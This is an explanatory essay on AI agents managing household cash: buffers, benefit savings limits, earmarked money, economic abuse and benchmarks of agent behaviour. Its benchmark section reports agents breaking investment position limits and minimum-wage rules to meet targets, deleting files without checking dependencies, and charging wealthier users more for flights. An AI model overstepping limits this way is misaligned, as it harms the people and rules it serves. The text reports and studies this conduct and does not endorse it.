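Druedahl and Jørgensen (2018), in *Precautionary borrowing and the credit card debt puzzle*, examine what happens when people can't count on being able to borrow later. A US card issuer can stop new borrowing at any time, but it can't demand immediate repayment of the existing balance. The customer has to pay only the interest and a minimum payment, typically 1% of the balance each month. Someone who has already borrowed can therefore keep most of the money for a long time, while someone relying on unused credit may lose access to it.

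In a simplified form of their model, the most a household can owe is

the larger of (1 − λ) × D and L

D is what the household owed in the previous quarter, and λ is the share it must repay each quarter, which Druedahl and Jørgensen set at 3%. L is the limit on new borrowing, which falls to zero if the issuer closes the card to new spending. A household that keeps its $1,500 debt could then still owe $1,455 a quarter later. If it had repaid $880, it could owe at most about $601. Repaying the $880 leaves its savings minus its debts unchanged, but the household no longer has that money to live on.

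Americans and their card issuers closed more than 275 million accounts between July 2008 and December 2012, which removed $1.7 trillion of available credit. Nobody knows how many of those accounts the issuers chose to close. For their main results, Druedahl and Jørgensen use an earlier estimate that people have a 2.63% chance of losing access to new credit each quarter, and they assume the risk is four times as high for the unemployed. In survey data from 2007 to 2009, 22% of card borrowers who had recently been unemployed no longer had a card, compared with 9% of other card borrowers, though some may have given up their cards by choice.

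In the model, 13% of households choose to hold both savings and card debt, about half the 25% in the survey data. They usually start doing so after their income falls, when keeping cash alongside expensive debt might look most careless to an agent. This share depends heavily on the risk of losing credit, and drops to 2.8% if that risk is only 0.5% per quarter.

Some evidence suggests that people do think this way. In *The Credit Card Debt Puzzle*, Gorbachev and Luengo-Prado (2016) studied about 3,500 Americans aged 39 to 47 in 2004. People whose perceived credit risk rose were more likely to go from having only savings to having both savings and card debt, and those whose perceived risk fell were more likely to do the reverse.

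But people who held both in 2008 were also more likely than savers to go through bankruptcy or foreclosure over the next four years. Some may have made their finances worse by keeping the debt, while others may have been right to expect trouble. Credit risk can't explain every case, since many of the Finnish minimum payers had plenty of unused credit as well as savings.

For the household in the example, keeping the $880 in savings instead of repaying the card costs $176 a year. The 2.63% quarterly risk of losing access to credit is about 10% a year. Even if the household needed the money every time that happened, keeping it would be worthwhile only if being without it did at least $1,740 of harm. An eviction would easily cost that much, but a delayed dental appointment probably wouldn't.

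The first few hundred dollars probably prevent the worst harm, so a compromise may be better. Keeping $300 would cost $60 a year and cover ten days of everyday spending. Someone with a secure job could reasonably keep less, and someone whose employer has just announced layoffs should keep more. That employee is likely to know about the layoffs long before they affect the account records.

### A rule for the buffer

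An agent can set a buffer by working out how much money might leave before more can arrive. After setting aside enough for known bills, it holds

buffer = the pth percentile of the largest net outflow within T days

Net outflow is money leaving the account minus money coming in. T is the time it takes to bring money back, and p is how safe the person wants to be. A buffer set at the 99th percentile is large enough in 99 periods out of 100.

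In an invented example, a household's everyday spending averages $30 a day, with a standard deviation of $25. The household also has a 0.3% chance each day of an unexpected $400 expense, or about one a year. No income arrives during the period, and one day's spending doesn't affect the next.

| Percentile | Money comes back in one day | Money comes back in five days |
|---|---|---|
| 95th | $70 | $250 |
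| 99th | $90 | $525 |
| 99.9th | $440 | $635 |

At the 99th percentile, a five-day transfer requires a buffer almost six times as large as a one-day transfer. Four more days of everyday spending explain only part of the increase. The rest comes from the $400 expense, because its probability rises from 0.3% over one day to 1.5% over five, which is above the 1% risk that the buffer leaves uncovered. Since a small change in transfer time can greatly change the buffer, an agent should plan for the slowest likely transfer, including weekends and bank holidays.

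A household with a buffer set at the 99th percentile would also run short in about half of all years, because a year has 73 five-day periods and each carries a 1% chance of a shortfall. To run short in no more than one year in twenty, it would need about $470 with one-day transfers and $645 with five-day transfers. The difference is smaller by this standard because both buffers have to cover a $400 expense.

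An agent can't choose the percentile p from the records, because p depends on how much the person minds running short. With five-day transfers, holding a buffer of $645 instead of $250 costs about $16 a year in lost interest at 4%, and the household would run short about once in twenty years instead of nearly four times a year. The agent can ask whether the person would accept that cost. Most people could answer easily, but few could say which percentile they want.

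The agent can learn about everyday spending from a few months of records, but rare expenses are much harder to estimate. About 11% of households with the risk in this example would go two years without a $400 emergency. An agent that relied only on those households' records would conclude that they didn't need to prepare for one. The agent should therefore combine each household's records with data from similar households, and ask about anything likely to fail soon, such as an old car.

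Past balances are a poor guide to how large a buffer a person wants. If an account often falls to $50 before payday, its owner may be content with that or may have had no choice. Gelman and colleagues argue that a low balance isn't necessarily a sign of short-sightedness, since people can get through a brief shortage by delaying payments.

The rule calls for keeping much more cash when the money would go toward a card repayment. If the household can't borrow the money again, T is the time it would take to rebuild its savings from its pay. At $100 a month, replacing $880 would take almost nine months. A few hundred dollars may be enough when the rest of the money is in a savings account and takes five days to withdraw, but over nine months a household could easily face several unexpected expenses or lose a job. The six-week estimate is therefore a more useful starting point for a card repayment.

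### Locking money away by default

An agent could also leave a household short of cash by saving a little too much each month. Studies of automatic pension enrolment suggest what can happen, because workers save unless they opt out and can't easily spend the money before retirement. Workers who don't cut their spending have to fund the contributions by running down other savings or borrowing.

In August 2010 the US Army began automatically enrolling new civilian employees in the federal retirement plan at 3% of their pay. In *Borrowing to Save?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2019) compared employees hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after. By about four years after hire, automatic enrolment had raised total contributions, including the employer's, by 4.1% of first-year salary.

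The researchers found no significant increase in credit card and other debt, excluding car loans and first mortgages. They estimated that this debt fell by 0.6% of salary, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.4% fall to a 1.2% rise. Someone with a starting salary of $40,000 would have $1,640 more in the pension and probably no more than $480 in extra debt of this kind.

The results for other debts are less certain. The main analysis found no significant rise in car loans or first mortgages, but some alternative analyses did, with estimates for mortgages as high as 16.9% of salary. A larger mortgage may have paid for a more valuable home. The published version (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2022) found little evidence of financial distress, with the possible exception of larger mortgage balances in foreclosure. These workers could borrow from their retirement accounts or make hardship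 withdrawals, so they still had some access to that money.

Britain introduced automatic enrolment at about 160,000 small employers at randomly assigned times between 2015 and 2017. The default contribution was then 2% of income, and the employee usually paid half of it, according to Warwick Business School's *Every little helps*. Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* that, over the first 41 months, each extra month of enrolment added £33 to £39 to the average enrolled worker's pension savings and £7 to their unsecured debt, such as overdrafts and personal loans.

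New debt therefore offset about a fifth of the extra saving. The debt offset a larger share of what workers gave up, since employers paid part of the contributions. But the February 2024 version reported that loan defaults fell and credit scores rose, so most workers seem to have managed the extra borrowing.

The American and British results are compatible. If new debt had offset a fifth of the extra saving in the US, debt would have risen by about 0.8% of salary, which is within the American confidence interval. The US study is good evidence against a large increase in card debt, but it can't rule out one of the size found in Britain.

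Both studies involved small contributions. For the household in the example, 3% of pay would be about $69 a month. The $500 a month that ChatGPT suggested in OpenAI's sample conversation would be about 22% of pay, and a household might not be able to adjust to that as easily.

Unlike an ordinary savings account, a pension also comes with employer contributions, which can make some borrowing worthwhile. If the household saved $69 at 4% and added $14 to its card debt at 24%, roughly the British proportion, it would earn $2.76 a year on the savings and pay $3.36 in interest on the new debt. Its savings would still have grown by $55 more than its debt, because it had spent less. But if its card balance rose by nearly as much as its savings, the agent should stop the transfers.

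## What account records do not show

Keeping more cash available can also do harm. Some people lose a benefit if they save more than a fixed amount, and that limit doesn't appear in their bank records. Others hold money for a relative, owe it to the tax office, or keep it where a violent partner can't find it. An agent could forecast every bill correctly and still get these cases wrong, because the constraint comes from a rule or from another person.

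### Savings limits in benefits

Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a US benefit for people with very little money who are 65 or older, blind or disabled. An individual can have no more than $2,000 in countable assets, and a couple no more than $3,000, according to the Social Security Administration's *Understanding Supplemental Security Income SSI Resources* (2026). Anyone even a dollar over the limit at the start of a month gets no SSI for that month, as Blondin (2026) points out in *This Is the U.S. Government’s Most Maddening Poverty Trap*. The rules date from 1989, according to Justice in Aging's *The Supplemental Security Income (SSI) Resource Limit and Common Solutions* (2026).

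The most an individual can receive from SSI is $994 a month in 2026, according to CMS's *2026 SSI and Spousal Impoverishment Standards*, and $1,029 from January 2027, according to the Social Security Administration's *SSI amounts for 2027*. For someone living on $994 a month, a six-week buffer is about $1,380, which leaves $620 for other savings under the $2,000 resource limit. If they already had $1,200 and an agent helped them save $100 a month, they would pass the limit in the ninth month.

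Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for working-age people on low incomes, reduces payments more gradually. According to the government's guidance, *Universal Credit*, savings below £6,000 have no effect. Between £6,000 and £16,000, the monthly payment falls by £4.35 for every £250 or part of £250. Above £16,000, people usually can't claim at all. The same limits apply to a couple's combined money.

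Both systems count current accounts as well as savings accounts, so the ordinary sweep changes nothing. Other transfers do.

| Transfer | Countable assets for SSI | Countable assets for Universal Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Own current account to own savings | No change | No change |
| Savings to a card debt | Fall | Fall |
| Savings to an ABLE account, a US account for disabled people | Fall, for balances up to $100,000 | Not applicable |
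| A relative's account to the person's own | Rise | Rise |
| Savings to a relative, as a gift | Fall, but SSI may stop for up to 36 months | May not fall, if the aim was to get more benefit |

Repaying debt can benefit people on Universal Credit even more than the textbook suggests. Suppose a claimant has £8,000 in savings and owes £2,000 on a card at 24%. The guidance doesn't subtract the debt from their savings, so the £2,000 above the £6,000 lower limit reduces their benefit by £34.80 a month. Paying off the card restores that amount and saves £40 a month in card interest, while the claimant loses about £7 a month in savings interest. *The Universal Credit Regulations 2013* specifically allow people to reduce their savings by paying a debt.

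Changing the names on an account can do much more damage than changing its interest rate. Suppose Rosa receives the full $994 of SSI, has $1,300 in her own account, and shares a $900 savings account that her sister funded entirely. Under the Social Security Administration's *How funds held in financial institution accounts are counted*, officials presume that the whole $900 is Rosa's because she is the only account holder on SSI. That brings her total to $2,200, above SSI's $2,000 resource limit. She can challenge the presumption by submitting statements from both sisters and the account records, and by taking her name off the account. If she succeeds, her total is $1,300, and the correction can also apply to past months.

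Suppose an agent notices that the joint account pays 0.38% and moves the $900 to an account in Rosa's name that pays 4%, earning an extra $2.70 a month. Everything in an account that Rosa alone owns and can spend from counts as hers, whatever its source, and she can't challenge that. If the money is still there at the start of the next month, she loses a $994 payment, about thirty years' worth of the extra interest.

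An agent can also put someone over the limit by waiting to pay a bill. Suppose an SSI recipient has $2,150 left over from earlier months on 30 June and a $300 bill due on 5 July. If the agent pays the bill on 30 June, the recipient starts July with $1,850. If it waits until 3 July, which would be sensible for most people, the recipient is over the limit on 1 July.

A benefit with an asset limit, such as SSI, usually appears in the account as a labelled deposit, so an agent can tell that someone receives it. But the agent may not see all of the person's accounts or their partner's, and it can't easily tell which money is exempt. For example, SSI doesn't count federal tax refunds for twelve months, so someone with $2,500 may still be under the $2,000 limit for an individual. The agent should explain that a limit exists, ask what total the person wants to stay below, and leave some room under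 that total.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has begun testing a scheme that requires banks to help check benefit claimants' eligibility, and has issued its first notice to a bank (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Banks can disclose balances but not statements (IBTimes UK, *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?*, 2026). The scheme's future is unclear, since the chancellor has reportedly abandoned a plan to let officials see claimants' savings (Lynch, *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped*, 2026). If the checks continue, an agent that gathered a family's money into one claimant's account could prompt an inquiry, and the balance alone wouldn't show officials whose money it was.

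### Tax on self-employed income

A self-employed person's account often holds money they will need for a future tax bill. In the UK, up to 22 months can pass between earning income and paying the tax on it (Grice, 2026, *Self-assessment tax shakeup could lead to 'brutal cash crunch' for self-employed*). A designer who started work in April 2026 may not pay any tax on that income until the end of January 2028. In the summer of 2027, an agent would see more than a year of records with no tax payment, and might use the money needed for tax to pay off a credit card.

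Some self-employed people's account records suggest that they set money aside for tax. *Mental accounting and tax compliance* (Muehlbacher, Hartl and Kirchler, 2017) cites advice to put at least 30% of revenue in a separate account, so if £900 goes into savings each time a client pays £3,000, an agent can reasonably guess that the money is for tax. But *Mental accounting of income tax and value added tax*, a questionnaire study of 350 self-employed people, found that some mentally separate tax from the rest of their takings while others don't. Muehlbacher and colleagues also found that people learn these habits from experience of paying tax, so those in their first year are probably the least likely to have records that show money set aside and the most likely to face a tax bill they haven't prepared for.

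An agent can ask whether the person's income arrives before or after tax. Few people would find that intrusive, and the answer applies to every later payment. The problem should also get easier to spot from April 2029, when the UK plans to start collecting smaller, regular tax payments during the year.

Where a person keeps money set aside for tax can also affect their benefits. Universal Credit doesn't count money in the accounts of a business that is still operating. Suppose a claimant has £5,500 in personal savings and £3,000 for tax in a business account that pays no interest. Moving the £3,000 into personal savings at 4% would earn £10 a month, but it would raise their personal savings to £8,500, which could cut their benefit by £43.50 a month.

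The claimant might avoid that loss. The department told MoneySavingExpert (2020) that savings for a self-employed person's tax bill wouldn't affect their entitlement, and Tax Adviser explains that the money should be in a business account or the claimant should have evidence of the amount. Moving the money out of the business account would therefore leave the claimant needing evidence they hadn't needed before. An agent should leave business accounts alone unless the owner asks.

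### Money held for others, or owed to them

In one common kind of savings club, twelve friends each put in $100 a month and take turns receiving the $1,200. One member may keep the contributions in an ordinary bank account until the payout. If an agent used the $1,200 to repay that member's credit card, it would save them about $20 a month in interest, but it would be using other people's money, and the friend whose turn it was would not be paid.

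When someone collects money for a group, the account records can show equal deposits from the same people every month, followed by a single payment out. The group might be flatmates who send their rent to one tenant, but the agent doesn't need to identify the arrangement, because it should leave the money where it is regardless. The records are much less helpful when a grandmother gives her grandson $2,000 to look after, because the deposit looks like a gift and there may be no further transactions for years.

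Money that an agent should not spend because it is earmarked can still count as capital when its holder claims benefits. The UK government's guidance on Universal Credit counts money in the claimant's name even if it belongs to someone else. *What counts as capital*, from Turn2us, a UK charity that advises on benefits, adds that claimants may sometimes be able to show that they hold money for another person. It also warns that the reason for saving usually makes no difference, even if the money is for bills. The rule therefore treats money as interchangeable, much as the textbook does.

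If someone is repaying a $3,000 interest-free loan from their parents at $100 a month, the agent would see only a monthly transfer to a relative, which could equally be rent, a share of the phone bill or support. Under the textbook rule of paying the highest-interest debt first, this month's $100 would go to a 24% card instead, saving $24 over a year. But the agent shouldn't redirect the transfer without asking, because the parents may be relying on the money or the borrower may have promised to repay them by Christmas.

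Regular support for relatives is much easier to predict than their emergencies. Someone who sends $300 to their mother abroad on the fifth of each month has a commitment that an agent can treat like rent. The main danger is that the agent classifies it as optional spending and suggests a cut. But when the mother needs an operation or a cousin's school fees go up, the sender's account shows nothing until the sender pays. A person with several dependent relatives may therefore need a larger buffer than their own bills would require.

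Some people also put money where they can't reach it quickly, so they can honestly tell a relative they don't have it to hand. Moving it to an instant-access account would remove that excuse, even if the new account paid more interest. But a family that expects help may also give it, and someone who stopped contributing to save interest might get no help when they lose their own job. An agent has no good way to weigh that. It can ask whether anyone else depends on this money and how much to keep available for them, without needing to know who they are.

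### Religious rules against interest

Many Muslims understand Islamic law to forbid both receiving and paying interest. For them, a higher rate would not make the sweep into a 4% savings account acceptable. Repaying a credit card from savings, however, stops interest payments, so a person who objects to interest may want to do it even more than someone who only wants to save money.

When a person objects to earning interest, the records usually show a large balance that has earned nothing for years, which looks just like inattention. Better evidence, which most records won't contain, would be a person receiving $3.12 in interest on 30 June and giving exactly $3.12 to charity the next day.

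An agent should not use names, donations to a mosque or spending during Ramadan to guess whether a customer avoids interest. Even if it often guessed the customer's religion correctly, it could still be wrong about interest, because Muslims differ on which products are acceptable and some people of other faiths or none also avoid interest. EU and UK data protection law also gives extra protection to information that reveals religious beliefs. The agent only needs to know whether it may use accounts that pay interest, and it can ask every customer that when they sign up. If a customer says no, the agent can mention accounts from Islamic banks that pay a share of profits instead, and let the customer judge whether those are acceptable.

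### Partners, joint accounts and hidden savings

Couples often keep some money apart for ordinary reasons, and Vihriälä's Finnish study has already given reason to be cautious about treating two partners' accounts as one. With a joint account, an agent must also work out whose instructions to follow. Either partner can usually withdraw the whole balance, so an agent acting for one of them could pay off that person's credit card with savings that both had built up. The bank would treat the payment as valid even though it left the other partner with an empty account.

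Requiring both partners to approve would prevent this, but it would also let a controlling partner block access to money the other needs. Since neither rule is safe for everyone, an agent should probably avoid starting large transfers out of joint savings and leave them to the couple.

Economic abuse makes these choices more serious. *Know Economic Abuse* (2022), a report by the UK domestic abuse charity Refuge, defines it as an attempt to control someone's ability to get, keep access to and use money. Examples include taking their money, blocking their access to bank accounts and putting debts in their name. Wiper, Barros Pena and Royal report that 1.2 million UK women had their access to their personal bank accounts restricted by a current or former partner in a single year. The banking trade body UK Finance (2024) cites 2.5 million women with restricted access to their accounts. The exact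 number is uncertain, but the problem is common enough for any widely used agent to encounter it.

A victim of abuse may be unable to leave without money. Nearly a quarter of UK women who had experienced economic abuse in the past year said it had stopped them from leaving a dangerous abuser, according to Surviving Economic Abuse's *Survivors' needs* (2025). The charity also says the main reason women return is lack of money, together with continued interference by the abuser.

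Suppose a woman gets $20 in cash back at the supermarket each week and pays it into an account her husband doesn't know about. After eighteen months, she has $1,560. She also owes $1,500 on a card whose statements her husband checks. An agent connected to both accounts would see the same opportunity as in the example household, and might message her, "Use your other savings to clear your card and save $300 a year."

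Asking for approval protects people from bad transfers, but if her husband sees that message on her phone, the request itself does the harm before she has approved anything. A weekly summary or a "total savings" figure on a shared tablet could reveal the account just as easily, as could an agent that finds old accounts and moves the money into one place. If she had approved the repayment, her husband would have seen $1,500 on the statement that he couldn't explain.

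Banks have started to design for this risk. Lloyds has added buttons that let people quickly exit web pages about financial abuse without leaving any browsing history, and the Co-operative Bank has an online form for disclosing abuse when it is safe, according to Which?'s *6 banking changes needed to help victims of financial abuse*. Some banks also offer sort codes that don't reveal where a customer lives. Banks still find it hard to act against an abusive customer without putting the victim at greater risk of harm or retaliation, according to Northumbria University's *Report calls on the UK banking industry to consider interventions*.

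An agent can reduce the danger without knowing who is at risk. It could notify people only that there is something to review, and show account names and balances only after they log in. If both partners use it, neither one's records should influence what it tells the other. Otherwise it might, for instance, reveal a wife's hidden savings by telling her husband that the couple could afford larger repayments. It should also let people leave accounts unconnected and never prompt them to add them. For someone whose partner knows her passwords, leaving an account unconnected is safer than any setting in the app.

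### Asking for the limit without the reason

Some developers might prefer to infer all this. Many people never answer questions, and a person whose savings are an escape fund has a great deal to lose if an agent treats them as spare. But guesses about rare circumstances are mostly wrong, even when the software is fairly good at them. Suppose 2% of users are hiding money from a controlling partner. A model detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

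0.02 × 0.8 / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.016 / 0.065 ≈ 25%

Three out of four flagged users would not be in this situation. Someone saving for a surprise party might be upset to find that their bank's software has labeled their husband a possible abuser. A correct guess may do more harm than a wrong one, because it creates a record that a partner, an employee or a court might later see.

The agent can avoid most of this by keeping the limit without the reason for it. To protect $1,560, it needs to know that the money isn't available, and it gains very little by also knowing that the owner is afraid. A few general settings, shown to every user, would cover most of the constraints that come from rules and other people.

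| What the person can set | What they needn't disclose |
|---|---|
| "Never move this account, or this much of it" | A tax debt, a relative's money or a plan to leave |
| "Keep my total savings below this amount" | A benefit |
| "Don't use accounts that pay interest" | A religion |
| "Don't mention this account in messages" | Who else reads them |

Bank staff and victims of abuse have suggested something similar for lending. According to Today's Family Lawyer, Wiper and colleagues brought together six victim-survivors and six professionals from five major UK banks, and one of the group's ideas was a flag that customers could add to their own accounts, such as "don't lend to me". The bank would see the instruction without needing to hear the history behind it. The flag is still a proposal, and the project has asked banks to help test whether its ideas are feasible.

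Such a mark should restrict only the agent. If it also stopped people from spending their own money, a controlling partner could use it to block someone's access to their wages. The list of marked accounts needs protection too, since a partner could use it to find those accounts.

The drawback of leaving out the reason is that the example household might mark all $1,500 of its "car" savings when only the insurance premium needs protecting. The agent could invite the household to add an amount and an end date, and mention once what the mark costs. It should not raise the subject again, because someone who has to keep defending a private decision will eventually explain it or give in.

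A mark also can't protect people from rules they don't know about. Rosa might never think to set a savings limit or realise that the name on her account matters. If the agent can see a deposit labelled SSI, it should tell her about the $2,000 limit after she logs in, since it can rely on her records without guessing about her life. It can also refuse to move money between accounts with different owners, which protects her even if she never reads the explanation.

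An agent can still use records to be more careful with people who don't answer. If an account has an unfamiliar pattern of deposits, or the person has never mentioned it, the agent has reason to leave the money alone without trying to find an explanation.

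## Do agents notice what is unsaid, and do people catch their errors?

An agent that acts on account records relies on a model to detect when a transfer would do harm, while one that asks for approval relies on a person. Researchers have tested both, mostly outside household finance, and neither has proved very dependable.

### Constraints a model could have looked up

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) used a simulated iPhone to test whether agents notice unstated limits. They work at Labelbox, which supplies data for training and testing AI. Each of their 205 scenarios starts with a short request that has hidden requirements. The agent sees the request and a list of available apps and settings, but has to explore the phone to find the requirements. A second language model simulates the phone, following written rules for what each action does. A third checks the outcome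 against a list of criteria, and the agent passes only if the outcome meets all of them.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to delete old interview recordings to free up storage. Four of the six recordings are older than the 90-day retention policy allows, but two of those belong to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* (2026), the test's public leaderboard, reports that Gemini 3 Flash checked Reminders and deleted only the two safe files, while GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 went by date alone and deleted all four. An agent that pays off a credit card with the "car" savings makes much the same mistake, because it treats the money as spare without checking what else depends on it.

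The best model in the original paper, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 leads the 30-entry leaderboard with 53.2%. The newest models listed, Claude Opus 4.7 (45.9%) and GPT-5.4 Pro (43.9%), scored lower than their predecessors, by about as much as the margin of error of nearly seven points. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do much better.

They also took fewer steps per scenario, which may have hurt them because agents often failed by acting before they had looked around. In one scenario about archiving old documents, 68% of agents never checked a field that marked some files as awaiting legal review. Extra time to think didn't reliably make up for not looking, and changed pass rates by between −3.4 and +1.5 points.

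These pass rates don't measure how often agents fail at everyday requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, which excluded easy requests. The agents also couldn't ask the user anything. But the test is easier than managing money in one way, because the phone always contained the answer and bank records may not.

### Guessing, and learning from rejected plans

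Models can meet some unstated requirements without looking anything up. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 plausible requirements for giving travel advice, explaining code and describing products, then left some of them out of the instructions. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met the missing requirement at least 98% of the time.

The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. Most household constraints are conditional in this way. For example, savings may be spare unless a premium is due. Training can teach a model what most users want, but not what one household's account is for.

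The models in that test were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the 41.1% is probably too low for current ones. Model updates are a more lasting concern. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than 20% after an update for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. An agent might leave a household's usual cushion alone for a year and then start drawing on it after an update, although the household had changed nothing.

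Accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the list of constraints in the model's instructions grew, so writing every constraint there isn't a complete solution. For a limit such as a minimum balance, it would be safer to have ordinary software block any transfer that would breach it, whatever the model decides.

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn about a constraint only when they propose a plan that breaks it. The plan is rejected, and the agent has to try again. The 307 tasks are household chores, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit when the house may have no iron or the user may dislike tools that get very hot.

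GPT-5 did best, producing a satisfactory plan in 67.75% of tasks, and needed about six rounds per task on average. Models had more trouble with constraints about what the user wanted than with constraints about what the house contained. They also broke user constraints that had already been revealed, on average about once every two tasks. When Liu and colleagues gave four models a running list of the constraints revealed so far, the models broke fewer of them, but three of the four improved their final success rate by less than three points.

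Gemini 3.1 Pro met all the constraints in 91% of tasks but produced a good plan in only 35%. An agent handling money could also meet every constraint and still plan badly. After the household refuses to clear its card, the agent might propose repaying $20. That would put nothing at risk but gain only $4 a year, when repaying $880 would gain $176.

Each chore in the main test had about 40 constraints, far more than a household has. People are also less patient than simulated users, and would probably stop reading well before the sixth proposal.

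### Agents with a target to meet

Even an agent that knows a limit may break it to reach a goal. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduced EconSafeBench, a set of 828 cases in which an economic goal conflicts with a rule. The cases are mostly about institutions. Agents manage portfolios, quote prices in a market, advise or lend to clients, set wages and run online platforms, but none manages a household's cash.

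For the same kind of decision, Ling and colleagues sometimes gave the agent only a goal, such as a target return, and sometimes had the user openly ask it to break a rule. The table shows how often the agents broke two of the rules: the legal minimum wage and a position limit, which caps how much of a fund can go into a single investment.

| Model | Position limit, return target only | Position limit, asked to break it | Minimum wage, cost target only | Minimum wage, asked to break it |
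|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 7% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 0% | 25% | 100% |

No model broke the position limit when a user asked it to, but several did when they were only trying to reach a return. A developer who tested an agent only with improper requests would have missed this problem. The pattern was reversed in the minimum wage results, however, and across all the cases most models broke more rules when asked. The position-limit figures also come from few cases, probably about 16 for each condition.

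The results of a longer test are more worrying for an agent with a savings goal. Agents managed a portfolio for 30 rounds, and the target return rose every ten rounds. All eight models kept to the limit for the first ten rounds. When the target then rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, they broke the limit in an average of 87.5% of their trades over the next ten rounds. GPT-5.4 broke it in every trade, although it had almost never done so in the test of single decisions. No model broke the limit when the target stayed fixed.

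An agent told to save $500 a month could face the same conflict in a month with a large dental bill. The person should therefore specify what takes priority when the agent can't meet the target, for example "save up to $500, but never take the current account below next month's rent".

The violation rates exclude cases where the agent did nothing. GLM-5 had the lowest overall rate, 8.5%, but it usually did nothing in some types of case, which would be costly for a household with card debt.

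### The missing test for household money

OpenAI's own benchmark is closer to household finance. More than 50 finance professionals helped OpenAI grade ChatGPT on difficult personal finance tasks. The score combines the experts' judgment of answer quality with a measure of accuracy. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model when the Finances feature launched, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5.

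The benchmark grades a model's answers and doesn't test it on making transfers. OpenAI says a good answer should consider goals and timing and be clear about when it needs more information, so the experts may have given credit for asking what savings are for. Readers can't tell from a single combined score whether they did. A model could lose only a few points for failing to ask about the insurance, even though the person's reply would determine whether the transfer helps or harms them.

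Other finance benchmarks mostly cover professional work. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) describes tests built around analysts' research and adds one based on wealth managers' duties. No published benchmark appears to give an agent a household's bank records and test whether it notices that some of the money isn't available to move.

The nearest equivalent, *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026), uses the messages and calendars of 100 fictional people, which hint at facts without stating them. For example, regular trips to a pharmacy might imply an illness. The user then makes a request that may conflict with one of those facts, such as asking whether to skip "the little pill" for a couple of days, and the agent has to decide whether to comply, warn, ask or refuse.

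The five models scored between 36% and 64% on these requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, and the other four were cheaper models. Each model got full marks three times in a row on fewer than 5% of the cases, though full marks also required citing the right evidence. The most common error was failing to recognise the constraint, followed by refusing unnecessarily.

An agent that notices a fact about someone may not use it in their interest. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes agents that inferred a user's wealth from their emails and chose flights partly on that basis. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the price gap linked to wealth reached $175 after reading just two emails. A similar agent might find the household's $1,500, fail to see that it was for insurance, and infer that the household could afford a more expensive flight.

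A useful test for household money would include pairs of households with identical balances, where one needs its savings for an insurance premium and the other has no such need. The agent might be able to learn this from last year's payments or by asking, or it might have no way to find out. An agent that always or never uses savings to pay off the credit card would fail one household in each pair. The results should report wrong transfers and missed gains separately, in dollars, because they rarely cost the same.

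### What automatic payments do to attention

Banks have let people automate card payments for years, so there is good evidence on how customers respond. Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues (2021), in *Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments*, used records from UK card issuers to follow customers who switched to paying the minimum automatically. Missed payments fell almost to zero, but customers also stopped making occasional larger payments, and their total payments fell by about 40%.

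Suppose someone pays £30 toward their credit card in ten months of the year and £150 in the other two, for a total of £600. If they automate the £30 and forget about the card, they pay £360, even though they could still pay more by hand at any time. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimate that people whose cards used automatic minimum payments at some point would have paid about 20% less in interest and fees if they hadn't switched to them, even allowing for late fees.

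People might switch because money is getting tight, which would also reduce their payments, so the researchers compared switchers with similar cardholders who didn't switch. They also did a separate analysis using the influence of other people's choices on whether someone switched. Both methods gave consistent results.

Automatic payment worked, but it also removed a monthly reason to look at the balance. An agent that moves money could remove many more. Someone who no longer pays bills or checks their balance before payday may be less likely to spot a problem when the agent proposes something unusual.

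*The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2024) tested a nudge to steer people away from paying only the minimum. The experiment included 40,708 people in the UK who had just opened a credit card. The control group saw the normal sign-up page. The treated group didn't see the option to pay the minimum automatically, though they could get the same result by choosing a low fixed amount.

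Hiding the option to pay the minimum automatically cut enrolment in it from 36.9% to 9.6%. Six months later, the share of people paying exactly the minimum was 23% lower, but card debt hadn't fallen significantly. Many people had chosen fixed payments barely above the minimum. Some had set up no automatic payment and missed more due dates, and others had cut back on extra manual payments.

The best explanation was a lack of cash. Among the participants whose daily bank balances the researchers could see, half had fallen to roughly zero at some point in the 90 days before they opened the card. A conventional measure, based on the balance at one moment, would have identified only 13% as short of cash. An agent that checked these accounts on a day when they held money would make the same mistake and conclude that their owners could afford to repay more.

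The two studies can be reconciled because their customers differed. Sakaguchi's customers had made larger payments before they switched, so they had the money at least sometimes, but many of the new cardholders didn't. An agent should find out whether a customer can afford to pay more before it treats low payments as neglect.

Companies should also be careful how they measure success. From the enrolment figures alone, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues would have wrongly expected debt to fall by about 4.5%. A company that counts approved repayments could be just as wrong if customers approve a $300 repayment and then have to put their groceries on the card.

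### How people review an agent's requests

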